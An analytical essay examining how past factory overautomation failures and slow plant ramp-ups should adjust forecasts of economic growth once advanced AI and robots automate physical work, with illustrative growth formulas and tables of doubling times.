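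Video of people at work is much cheaper to collect. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained a model on over a million hours of such video, filmed in first person, which the company equates to about 170 years of waking life. Human data does seem to help. In Figure's home trials, a model trained with the company's human-behaviour data completed 56 percent of the jobs, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without it.

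Simulation is cheaper still, and Qwen-VLA's developers used 7.2 million simulated robot trajectories for their model. But Kadam and Parsa report that in tests of RT-1, an early robot model, the diversity of the data mattered more than the amount. A million simulated grasps of the same box may add little, and a cable snagging on a manual is harder to simulate than a box sitting on a table.

Robots already at work could supply data on the rare failures that other data lacks. One robot with 99.99 percent success, at a cycle a minute, would fail about once a month. A thousand such robots doing the same job would together fail 48 times a shift, and every robot could learn from each failure. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) describes an industrial system that feeds data from its deployments back into training. Physical Intelligence reports that human interventions fell by half when it added data from Weave,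 a company that uses its models, to the early stage of training.

The warehouse robots earned money while people helped with the last few percent, so companies can start building up a fleet before its robots are fully reliable. This makes a permanent shortage of data unlikely for common jobs such as packing. A shortage is more likely for jobs that only a few machines in the world would ever do, such as commissioning a new type of machine tool.

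### Can robots manage without touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, doubts that training robots on more video would give them human dexterity, because video doesn't record what a hand feels, such as a plug catching in its socket.

Remote demonstrations also often lack touch, since an operator with a headset and hand controllers usually can't feel what the gripper is touching. If the operator can still do the job, it doesn't need touch, and a robot could in principle learn it from images. Otherwise, the robot has no good demonstrations to copy. At Siemens, people normally shake each bag and curl it to fit the package, but operators found both movements hard to do consistently through the robot. Zhu and colleagues used a simpler method without them, and the most common failure was that the bag's contents ended up in the wrong place.

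Robot makers seem to agree that touch is useful. Xiaomi combined its VLA with a second model that adjusts the robot's grasp using touch, and Figure 03 has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms. So Brooks's objection applies more strongly to training on video alone than to robots that collect their own touch data as they work. Those robots are new, though, and will need time to collect enough of it.

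### Is hardware the bottleneck?

Binder thinks the main problem is control. "Hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation", Binder writes, pointing out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, two rigid fingers on a cable. If a person can do skilled work through such simple hardware, a sufficiently capable AI should be able to as well. Denain and Rivière give some support to this view, noting that Physical Intelligence's models have done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

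Computing power doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. The Siemens robots ran their model on a single graphics card in an industrial computer, although Bara assumes that dexterous manipulation needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, at least a hundred times more than reasoning. The robots didn't match a human packer, so their hardware doesn't show how much computing a fully capable robot would need.

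Binder's examples show that simple hardware can do skilled work, but not that it can do it at factory speed. Companies used remote manipulators where a person couldn't safely go, so slow work was acceptable. People with split hooks can also feel some of the load through the cable. At Liuzhou, people were already controlling the robots, yet the robots were still slow and awkward. The remote connection probably caused some of this, since Zhu and colleagues found that delays made operators overcorrect. An AI running on the robot itself would have less delay.

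Durability is a hardware problem that better control can reduce but not remove. At BMW, Figure 02's forearm failed more often than any other part because it packs three joints' worth of movement into a small space that gets hot. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model. Tesla is also still struggling with Optimus's hands. A robot that can do a job but often breaks down would leave repair work for people or other robots.

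Binder argues that robots need not copy human hands. A factory could mount a tool directly on an arm, just as an AI that writes code doesn't need a keyboard. Some car makers have similar ideas. GM is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs, and Ben Armstrong of MIT told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", as Carscoops reports. Simpler machines would probably be cheaper and last longer. But a tool that fits one job may not fit the next, which has long been the weakness of fixed automation.

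## Are past overautomation failures a fair guide to factories run by advanced AI?

Robots still struggle with some factory jobs, but that alone doesn't make the failures at GM, Tesla and Boeing a good guide to factories run by much more capable AI. Forecasters can object that these failures are unusually famous, that the growth models assume abilities the old machines lacked, that the companies could hire people when their machines fell short, and that AI would be a far better engineer than the people who designed those lines. Each objection has some merit, but they apply to different parts of the evidence.

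### Famous failures and quiet successes

Failures at well-known companies attract more attention than successes. Suppose 20 of 100 large automation projects fail, and journalists write about 80 percent of the failures but only 10 percent of the successes. Readers would see 16 failures and eight successes, and might conclude that two thirds of such projects fail when the real share is a fifth. These numbers are invented, but a list of remembered cases could easily be this misleading.

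Some automation efforts succeeded in the same decade as GM's troubles. BMW had 400 robots in its Munich body shop in 1982, the year GM announced its "factory of the future". It now has more than 1,200 there and expects to pass 2,000, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Humanising Automation*. *Japan's Role in a Post-Fordist Age* (1989) describes a FANUC factory in Niigata where robots made parts for other robots at night, unattended and in the dark.

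Chip makers have automated further. At Bosch's plant in Dresden, machines do all of the roughly 250 steps that turn a wafer (a thin disc of silicon) into power chips over six weeks, according to Bosch (2021). More complex circuits take about 700 steps.

This works partly because the material is uniform. A wafer in Dresden is a disc 300 millimetres across that can hold 31,000 chips, so the machines handle thousands of products by moving a single standard object. People couldn't make structures a fraction of a micrometre wide by hand, so engineers had to design the process for machines from the start. Body welding and unattended machining have some of the same advantages, because the parts are rigid and fixtures hold them in known positions.

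Final assembly of cars has few of these advantages. In Western Europe, machines do 20 to 35 percent of it, according to a consultant quoted in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *How far can vehicle assembly automation really go?*. At BMW's new plant in Debrecen, Hungary, people do all the assembly. BMW knows how to run robots, so the contrast with its Munich body shop must come from the work itself or the cost of automating it.

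The successes therefore show that automation fails less often than some assume, but not that machines can do every job. Companies mostly try to automate jobs they think machines can do, so even a complete list of past projects would leave out the jobs nobody has tried to automate. Full automation requires automating those jobs too.

Publicity can also make successes look more complete than they are. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes FANUC robots assembling other robots around the clock in a fully automated facility, which is more than FANUC claims. Bosch expected to need up to 700 people in Dresden to monitor production and maintain the machines, and it had about 480 employees there in August 2023. *Infineon opens largest power chip/logic fab in Germany* (Brown, 2026) reports that the chip maker Infineon opened a €5 billion plant in the same city in July 2026 and expects it to create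 1,000 direct jobs. AI could take over much of the monitoring, but robots would have to do the maintenance.

Selection bias matters much less for the evidence on slow ramp-ups. RAND did not choose the process plants it studied for being notorious, and half of them still missed their output goals.

### Can failed factories count against a forecast that assumes success?

The growth models assume machines that can already do every job. GM's robots sprayed each other with paint, so their failure is no evidence of how fast an economy would grow with robots that could do the work.

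Binder compares sceptics to William Leahy, the American admiral who told President Truman, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's experience didn't help him because the bomb relied on different physics. Experience with robots that could neither see nor think might be just as unhelpful for judging robots run by advanced AI.

Past overautomation failures are a fair guide to some of the problems an AI-run factory would face, but not all. Better control might stop robots from painting each other, but gears would still wear out and suppliers would still send bad parts. Because the forecast is conditional on sufficiently capable AI, forecasters can always explain a failure by saying the AI wasn't capable enough yet, so no failed factory could ever refute the predicted growth rate. The forecast is useful for planning only if people can tell when AI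 is about to become capable enough.

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will automate physical work after it automates mental work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would need real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and could therefore operate a robot too. Forethought expects a longer gap, because physical tasks are more varied and data on them costs more to collect. It also guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. Physical work has lagged so far. Binder notes that AI systems already produce original proofs of long-open mathematical problems and write most of the code at the leading AI companies, while BMW's humanoid robots are still slower than its workers.

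The factory record is most useful as evidence of how companies misjudge readiness for automation. GM expected its robots to make production both cheaper and more flexible. Armstrong and Shah argue that companies that automate tend to lose in flexibility what they gain in productivity, and call this "zero-sum automation". Tesla told shareholders it was confident of meeting its Model 3 targets, then missed them by months. GM and Tesla were too optimistic even though they had engineers on site and a lot of money at stake.

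Similar predictions are common now. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reports that the research firm Gartner expects at least one carmaker to have a fully automated assembly line before the end of the decade. The analyst who gave the forecast also says that in most cases only people can install wiring harnesses. In April, Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla was mass-producing the Cybercab, a car designed to have no driver, before its software could drive safely without one. A company could make the same mistake by building a factory for robots before the AI to run it was ready.

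However, such a mistake might cost less than GM's did. Older automation left manufacturers "stuck in a moment of time", as Ben Armstrong puts it in The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived*, whereas a robot can now switch to another job after a change to its code. If the hardware is good enough, a software update could make a factory full of disappointing robots productive, an option GM didn't have. But a software update can't make a weak wrist durable, so manufacturers still run a considerable risk of having to scrap equipment if their robots' hands keep breaking.

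### What if there had been nobody to hire?

Going back to people made sense for GM, Tesla and Boeing because people were available at a reasonable wage. For example, a station that runs around the clock might need four workers at $70,000 a year each, or $280,000 in total. If automating it costs $200,000 a year in equipment and repairs and still requires two workers, the total rises to $340,000, and the company would be right to remove the robots.

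Now suppose a shortage of workers doubles their pay to $140,000. The manual station costs $560,000 a year and the automated one $480,000, so the company keeps the robots even though they work no better than before. In an industrial explosion, the shortage could be so severe that no wage would bring in enough workers, and machines that saved any labour might then be worth keeping.

Money does seem to explain part of the low automation in car assembly. Pedro Pacheco, the Gartner analyst, says many Western plants have more capacity than they need, so their owners see little reason to pay for more machines. Chinese manufacturers and new companies are automating much more eagerly. The 20 to 35 percent figure for Western Europe is therefore probably lower than today's machines could reach if labour were scarce.

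But the argument fails if the automated station needs more human work than the manual one. If it took five workers, higher pay would raise its costs by more than the manual station's. Boeing's fuselage robots and two of GM's newest automated plants seem to have had this problem, so a labour shortage would have given neither company a reason to persist with those machines as they were. Tesla's heavily automated assembly line, by contrast, cost about the same per car as its simpler one, so if the automated line used less labour, higher wages would have made it the cheaper of the two.

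Real labour shortages haven't produced much automated assembly either. *American Auto Factories Boost Investment in Robots* (Weber, 2025) reports that American carmakers installed 13,700 robots in 2024, 10.7 percent more than the year before, partly because they were short of workers. They used them mainly in body and paint shops, where robots already worked well. Toyota automated assembly at Tahara in response to a labour shortage too, but the automation did not last. These shortages were mild compared with a world where nobody is left to hire, but they show that machines don't become more reliable just because workers are scarce.

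A better version of the objection is that once people had taken a job back, the company had much less reason to keep fixing the machine. The record therefore shows when companies gave up, but we don't know how long their engineers would have needed to make the machines work. If no workers had been available, they would have had to continue. So the rehiring is poor evidence that a job is impossible to automate, though the months or years of trouble before it are still evidence that automating the job was difficult.

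### Could AI design the difficulty away?

Assembly is hard for robots partly because engineers design products for human hands. In the 1980s IBM designed its Proprinter printer without screws, springs, pulleys or belts so that an automated line could build it. HomeComputerMuseum's *IBM Proprinter 4201* credits the design with lower manufacturing costs and higher reliability. Assembly Magazine's *Design for Robotic Assembly* (2005) recommends products that a robot can build in layers from the bottom up, with parts that snap together and stay where the robot puts them.

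AI could do this kind of redesign for far more products than human engineers have time for, and could also design the machines. *Toward deep automation*, an essay on how AI might change manufacturing, argues against imagining factories full of humanoid robots. For a product that requires 1,000 motions, a chain of 1,000 simple machines, each making one motion, can match the output of 1,000 general-purpose robots working in parallel. If each simple machine costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much per dollar of equipment.

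A chain that long would be vulnerable to breakdowns. By Buzacott's formula, 1,000 machines in a row without buffers, each working 99.9 percent of the time, would deliver 50 percent of their full output. At 99 percent each, they would deliver only 9 percent. Even at 9 percent, the chain would produce about 90 times as much per dollar as the robots, if the essay's illustrative costs and speeds were right. So unreliability alone would not rule out this design for a product made in huge numbers.

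Building the chain is harder. *Toward deep automation* treats the assembly of unique, specialised machines as one of the most challenging parts of automation but one of the least important, because it is rare. It also allows for human labour where necessary. That is reasonable in an ordinary economy. But in Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, so building machines would be one of the main jobs. Designers would have to standardise most of those machines too, or rely on robots with something like human adaptability to assemble them.

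Removing people would also remove some restrictions on robots. American workplace safety guidelines require companies to fence robots off, slow them down around people and cut their power during maintenance, according to Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*. GM, Tesla and Boeing all ran plants in which people and robots worked near each other. Their experience may therefore understate what robots could do in a plant without people, although a company would have to replace nearly all its workers before it could benefit.

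Redesign can slow a ramp-up because it replaces familiar parts and steps with new ones. Tesla had already simplified the Model 3 to suit its robots, and still ran into months of trouble. It is now trying a more radical change with the Cybercab. InsideEVs reports that Tesla plans to assemble sections of the car in separate areas and join them at the end, which should lower costs, save floor space and speed up production. But Musk warned in January 2026 that early production of the Cybercab and Optimus would be "agonizingly slow", because almost everything about them was new. According to Fortune (2026), he said that the speed of a ramp-up is inversely proportional to the number of new parts and steps.

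Musk's rule has the same basis as RAND's finding about unproven steps, and it applies to redesign by AI as much as by people. Even printers, which engineers simplified successfully, were slow to get into production. A grant summary on Grantome describes a robotic line meant to assemble about 100,000 printers a month, where one of the key problems was the extra time needed to reach full volume with each new or redesigned product.

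### What can simulation miss?

AI might shorten these ramp-ups by finding faults in a simulation before anyone builds the line. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Bosch's new 300-millimeter wafer fab* (2021) reports that Bosch has a digital twin, or detailed computer model, of its Dresden plant, which lets engineers try out changes without stopping production. Infineon used a digital twin and AI to plan the layout of its new plant, and expects digital tools to let it increase production twice as fast as before. The plant opened only in July 2026, so the faster increase is still only a plan.

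The best evidence on what engineers could have foreseen is much older. In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) studied two new machines that a computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories. One checked the solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on them. In the first two years, the factories found 27 problems serious enough to repair, 22 of which surprised both the designers and the users.

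One surprise was that the boards varied in colour. The component-placing machine used a camera to find metal patterns on each board. The designers had tested it on green boards that the factory had sent them, but some boards were light yellow, and the camera sometimes couldn't make out the patterns against that colour. Workers knew about the variation, but nobody had asked them about it, and they had no reason to think it mattered.

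In 15 of the 22 cases, the information needed to prevent the problem already existed when the engineers designed the machine, and in ten of those the designers had it. In one case, the designers knew that the factory used solder paste, but they tested the machine with adhesive tape to avoid the expense of handling hazardous materials. In the factory, components slid sideways off the small mounds of paste. An AI that had access to all the company's records and questioned every worker might have caught many of these problems. This supports the forecasters, because it suggests that up to two thirds of the surprises were avoidable in principle.

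The problem would still have been difficult to foresee. A circuit board has many properties, including colour, weight and flexibility, and yellow mattered only because of the camera and lighting the engineers had chosen. A perfect simulation would have revealed the problem, but somebody would first have had to measure the boards' colour and include it in the model.

The other seven problems came from changes after installation. In one case, engineers made the plastic film on the boards slightly thinner to solve an unrelated problem. The inspection machine's measurements then became unreliable because more of its laser light passed through the film and reflected off metal inside the board. An AI running the whole factory might have checked for such side effects before changing the film. But the faster AI improves products and processes, the more often it will create new combinations of them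 to check.

The study covers only two machines at one company and leaves out problems that nobody had diagnosed. Still, most of the problems that came from existing conditions in the factory appeared within a month of installation. If AI could diagnose and repair them within days, much of a ramp-up's early trouble might be over quickly, which would favor fast growth.

Wear takes longer to detect. Suppose a robot's wrist usually fails after 10,000 hours of work. A thousand new robots could work 10,000 hours between them in ten hours, which would be a good test for random faults, but each wrist would have only ten hours of wear. A single robot would need almost 14 months of continuous work to reach 10,000 hours. Engineers can shorten the test with heavier loads or higher temperatures, provided these make the wrist fail in the same way as ordinary use.

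AI could also immediately share what it learned at one plant with all the others, whereas GM struggled for decades to copy NUMMI. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, found that engineers solving problems with new equipment depended on clues and resources that differed from place to place. Cameras and sensors would give an AI some of those clues without anyone traveling. The lessons would transfer best between identical plants that bought parts from the same suppliers. But identical plants also share hidden faults, so a badly designed gear might fail in all of them at about the same time.

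### Which parts of the record carry over?

The record is most relevant to the first robot factories. People will still decide when to build them, capable robots will work beside unreliable ones, and much of the equipment will be new. These conditions resemble Hamtramck in 1985 more than the economy in Binder's equations. The table shows how far each kind of evidence applies.

| Evidence from past factories | How well it transfers | Reason |
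|---|---|---|
| Companies overestimated how ready their machines were | Strongly, for the first robot factories | Investors and managers will have similar reasons to be optimistic, although AI might give them better advice |
| New equipment caused trouble when it started up | Strongly for new designs, weakly for exact copies | The trouble depends mostly on how much is new |
| Ramp-ups took many months | Weakly | AI could diagnose faults much faster, but parts still take time to make and wear still takes time to appear |
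| People kept most assembly jobs | Weakly | Better robots, redesigned products and scarce labour could all change this |
| Companies went back to using people | Not at all once there is nobody left to hire | The choice depended on workers being available |
| Attempts at near-total automation failed | Not at all as evidence about growth after full automation | None of the companies reached the starting point of the growth models |

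Even a forecaster who accepts all the objections should therefore expect a difficult start. The objections are much stronger against using GM's or Tesla's experience to make predictions about the hundredth copy of a factory that already works.

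## How much should the record change the forecast numbers?

Trouble at a first plant slows a whole economy only if many plants are first plants, or if the trouble lasts. A short formula shows how much growth would fall in each case. The results below are illustrations, not forecasts by Binder or Forethought.

### A growth formula with slow factories in it

*g* = *u a e*^(−*gL*) − *d*

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of capital, *a* is how much new capital each dollar of working capital would make in a year if everything went to plan, and *u* is the share of that planned output that plants deliver. *L* is the delay in years before new capital starts work, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a similar formula for a one-industry economy, but without *u* and *d*.

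With *a* = 0.87, *d* = 0.07, *u* = 1 and *L* = 0, each dollar of capital makes 87 cents of new capital a year, and 7 cents of that replaces what wears out. The remaining 80 cents is growth, so *g* is 0.80 and the doubling time is 0.693/0.80, or 0.87 years. This growth rate is within 0.01 of the 0.79 that Binder gets for an economy running around the clock with no construction lags.

Now suppose plants deliver 70 percent of plan and new capital takes a year to start work. Each dollar of capital makes only 61 cents of new capital. The capital that starts work today was also made by last year's smaller economy. If growth is 0.36 a year, last year's economy was 70 percent of today's size, so only about 43 cents of new capital starts work per dollar already installed. Subtracting 7 cents for wear leaves 36 cents, which matches the assumed growth rate and gives a doubling time of 1.9 years.

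### Why 70 percent and one year?

Both numbers come mainly from the process plants RAND studied. Plants with unproven steps averaged 66 percent of design capacity and those without averaged 94 percent, a ratio of 0.70.

The one-year lag has two parts. A plant that takes 20 months to build ties up the average piece of capital for about ten. The slow start then adds roughly two months of lost production, compared with running from the first day at the 72 percent of design capacity that the plants averaged later. (Measured against the planned 85 percent, they lost three and a half months, but *u* already covers the part of the shortfall that persists.)

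Applying 0.7 to every plant forever is pessimistic. If plants ran at 70 percent for a year and then reached their planned output, about two fifths of the capital would be in its first year at any time, and *u* for the whole economy would be about 0.88. With the same one-year lag, the doubling time would be 1.6 years. The 1.9-year figure therefore describes an economy whose plants never reach their planned output, or one that changes its designs so quickly that owners are always still learning to run most of their plants.

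| Illustrative case | *u* | *L* (years) | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan, no lag | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| Copies of a plant that works | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Plants like the average process plant, built in under a year | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Every plant is the first of its kind | 0.7 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| Every plant is as troubled as Hamtramck, and takes three years to build | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 2.9 |

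Even the growth in the last row is extraordinarily fast by historical standards. An economy with a one-year lag would take ten years to double only if its plants ran permanently at about 17 percent of plan. No group of factories in the record did that badly, so anyone who expects slow growth after full automation needs a reason other than factories falling short of plan.

Other inputs matter about as much as slow factories do. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, running the whole economy on solar panels and batteries cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.45 a year. In the formula, a one-year lag with *u* still at 1 cuts growth from 0.80 to 0.47.

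People would also consume some of the output. If they consumed half, the doubling time would rise from 1.0 to 2.1 years for copied plants and from 1.9 to 3.8 years for first-of-a-kind plants. These longer times are a better guide to how soon households would become richer.

### Counting a delay twice

Binder's published doubling time of 1.2 years already includes some lag, so the correct method is to remove that lag before adding the new one. Binder's growth rate with costlier mining and energy but no lag is 0.70, which the formula gives when *a* = 0.77. With *u* = 0.7 and *L* = 1, the doubling time is then 2.2 years. Multiplying 1.2 years by the whole slowdown in the table, a factor of about 2.2 (from 0.87 to 1.9 years), would give 2.6 years, but this would count some of the lag twice.

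The forecast numbers already include some waiting before any lag is added. Investors who wait two years for a factory have to finance it during construction, and Binder notes that at 5 percent interest this adds about 10 percent to the measured cost of capital. The later version of the model also includes a separate commissioning time for each of 19 industries, so for those industries only the part of the ramp-up after commissioning should go into *L*.

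A forecast can also count low utilisation twice. Switching Binder's model from emergency to current utilisation lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.56, which is roughly what setting *u* to 0.73 does. So a forecast that uses current utilisation already assumes that plants run well below their best, and cutting it by another 30 percent would mean that new robot factories run much worse than ordinary American plants do today. That may be true of the first few factories, but it would be a strange assumption about all of them.

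### The first doubling

The long-run growth rate says little about the first few years, when there are hardly any robot factories to copy. For this period, the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* has a simple model in which investors put a share *f* of national output each year into a separate robot economy. That economy grows as large as the old one, doubling total output, in

*T* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*f*)

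years, where *k* is the amount of capital needed per dollar of yearly output.

Binder sets *f* at 13 percent, about what Americans now spend on structures, equipment and housing combined, and calls it a rough upper bound. For *k*, Binder uses the approximate ratio in today's economy. Setting *k* to 3 comes close to the published results. With growth of 0.6 a year, the first doubling then takes 4.5 years when *f* is 13 percent and 12.5 years when *f* is 0.1 percent, compared with about five and about twelve in Binder.

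With *k* = 3 and *f* = 0.13, the first doubling takes 3.7 years if growth is 0.80 and 6.2 years if it is 0.36. The exact value of *k* makes little difference. With *k* = 4, the two times would be about four and seven years.

But 6.2 years is too short if new capital takes a year to start producing, because in the formula the investors' own contributions start producing immediately. If those contributions also take a year, the first doubling takes about eight years.

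Binder's 71-industry model gives a similar range. The first doubling of energy output takes 2.4 years if factories run at emergency utilisation and 4.3 years if they run at current utilisation. Adding only a one-year lag to the 2.4-year case raises it to 5.6 years. Binder does not publish a case with both problems, but adding the two delays to 2.4 years gives about seven and a half. So if the first robot factories are as troublesome as other first-of-a-kind plants, it would be reasonable to raise Binder's four to five years to roughly six to eight.

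Binder finds that tearing down existing buildings and machines to reuse their materials would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and houses aren't useful for making robots.

### A late start or slow growth?

The next table shows when output would double, and when it would reach eight times its starting level, for four dates of full automation. The starting date of 2035 is arbitrary. In the simple formula, "to plan" means growth of 0.80 a year and "slow factories" means growth of 0.36 a year.

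| Full automation at the start of | Output doubles, to plan | Output doubles, slow factories | Eightfold, to plan | Eightfold, slow factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2038 | 2041 | 2041 | 2046 |
| 2037 (two years late) | 2040 | 2043 | 2043 | 2048 |
| 2040 (five years late) | 2043 | 2046 | 2046 | 2051 |
| 2045 (ten years late) | 2048 | 2051 | 2051 | 2056 |

Slow factory ramp-ups postpone the first doubling by two and a half years. A two-year delay in full automation postpones it by slightly less, a five-year delay by twice as much, and a ten-year delay by four times as much. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. The effect of slow ramp-ups is also small next to that uncertainty, at least for the first doubling.

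Slow growth matters more later on, because it adds to the delay with each doubling of output, while the delay from a late start stays the same. By the time output has grown eightfold, slow factories have added more than five years of delay.

The speed of growth also matters more than its start date to anyone worried about one country getting ahead of another. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. With a doubling time of 1.9 years, the same head start means only about twice the production. The slower growth implied by the factory record therefore gives a lagging country somewhat more time to catch up, whatever year the growth begins.

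### Discounting announced targets

When a company announces a schedule for making a new product on a new line, a crude rule is to double the time remaining, since the Model 3 line and the process plants both took about twice as long to start up as planned.

Tesla's Optimus robot has done slightly worse. In April 2024 Musk said deliveries to other companies would begin in 2025 (Morris 2024), and by July he was hoping for high production for other companies in 2026. The target is now late 2027, according to Lambert. Even if Tesla meets that date, it will have taken about 44 months from the April 2024 announcement, more than twice the 20 months, at most, that Musk had allowed.

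Doubling the remaining time would move those deliveries from the end of 2027 to early 2029, and Tesla's goal of 20,000 robots a week from October 2027 to October 2028 or later. The rule is based on only three cases, two of them from the same company, and all three lasted months or a few years, so there is no good reason to apply it to a forecast that AI will automate everything by 2035.

Announced production rates need a separate discount, which depends on whether the forecast is for one plant or many. A single line may produce almost nothing on its target date and still reach its planned rate later, as the Model 3 line did, so it makes sense to push back the date and keep the rate. Across many plants, some will never reach their planned rates, so 70 to 85 percent of the announced total is a better guess. Denain and Rivière apply a similar discount when they estimate how much floor space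 robot factories need. They assume that RoboFab will eventually reach 60 percent of its stated target, although its output so far is at most 5 percent of that target.

A company's long-term ambition deserves a much larger discount than a production rate for which it has already installed the machines. Besides its million-a-year line at Fremont, Tesla eventually wants to make ten million robots a year in Texas, as 易 reports. Tesla delivered 486,500 cars in the third quarter of 2026, so the Texas figure would be about five times its current car output. It is also the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for global humanoid production at the end of 2030. If a forecaster adds up announcements like this one, the total will be more robots than anyone could supply gears for.

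### What share of the work is proven?

A high target for robot output may not be evidence of full automation. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Tesla shares first look at Optimus pilot production line in Fremont Factory* that Tesla showed visitors the line alongside graphics in which it promised a million robots a year and 12,000 human jobs. That is one job for every 83 robots made per year. Some of the jobs may be off the line, but Tesla is clearly not planning a factory without people. Meeting the output target would be good evidence about how fast production can ramp up, but weak evidence that robots can build robots.

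It would be better to ask anyone announcing an automated factory what share of the working hours machines have already taken over at production speed. A job should count when a robot has kept up with a real line for weeks and the company has published how often people had to help, not when a video shows a robot doing it once. Suppose robots have demonstrated 95 percent of the work but done only 60 percent at production speed. If people still had to do the other 40 percent, output could grow 2.5-fold before labour ran short, rather than the 20-fold that the demonstrations imply.

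If 98 percent of a plant's 200 steps are proven, four are still unproven, and any one of them could stop a line with no buffers between steps.

Forethought expects AI to automate physical tasks later than cognitive ones. If so, full automation will come after AI can do any office job, and a growth calculation that starts from the forecast date for that ability will put every later date too early.

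### First plants and tenth plants

A forecast should discount the first plant of a new design more than later copies. For the first plant, *u* = 0.7 and *L* = 1 are reasonable values. For the tenth copy, *u* could be close to 1 and the lag a few months, provided that the earlier copies work and the suppliers can keep up. If half of all investment went into first-of-a-kind plants and half into copies, the economy would double in about 1.4 years.

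The discount for a repeat plant should depend on how much has changed since the last one. A tenth factory is more like a first if it makes a robot with new hands, new gears and a new assembly method. Tesla's Texas factory will be its second for Optimus, but 易 describes the line there as a second-generation design, so it should get only part of the discount for an exact copy.

### Reasons to adjust less, or more

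The best reason for a smaller discount would be a second robot factory that used the same robots and ordinary suppliers but reached its planned production rate much faster than the first. Months of published figures on cycle times and human help would also justify a smaller discount. Evidence that AI had cut the time needed to diagnose faults on a new line would too, because money can't easily shorten that part of the ramp-up.

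New plants might even produce more than planned, since Binder expects a robot economy to exceed the emergency level of utilisation. If *u* were 1.2, the economy would double in about a year even with a half-year lag. At the theoretical maximum, with every plant running every hour of the week, *u* would be about 1.5.

A larger discount makes sense when a company keeps moving its dates, won't publish its output, or is still redesigning the product while it builds the line. All three apply to Optimus. Lambert also reports that Optimus's AI can't generalise to new tasks, so fixing the hands and the supply chain would not be enough to make the robot useful.

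Poor durability would slow growth in a different way, by raising *d*. A value of 0.07 means that capital lasts about 14 years on average. If it lasted only five, *d* would be 0.20, and the doubling time for first-of-a-kind plants would lengthen from 1.9 years to 2.6. Fragile robot hands alone would not have such a large effect, since robots are a small part of the capital in Binder's economy. Presses, furnaces and machine tools would also have to wear out early, perhaps from running around the clock.
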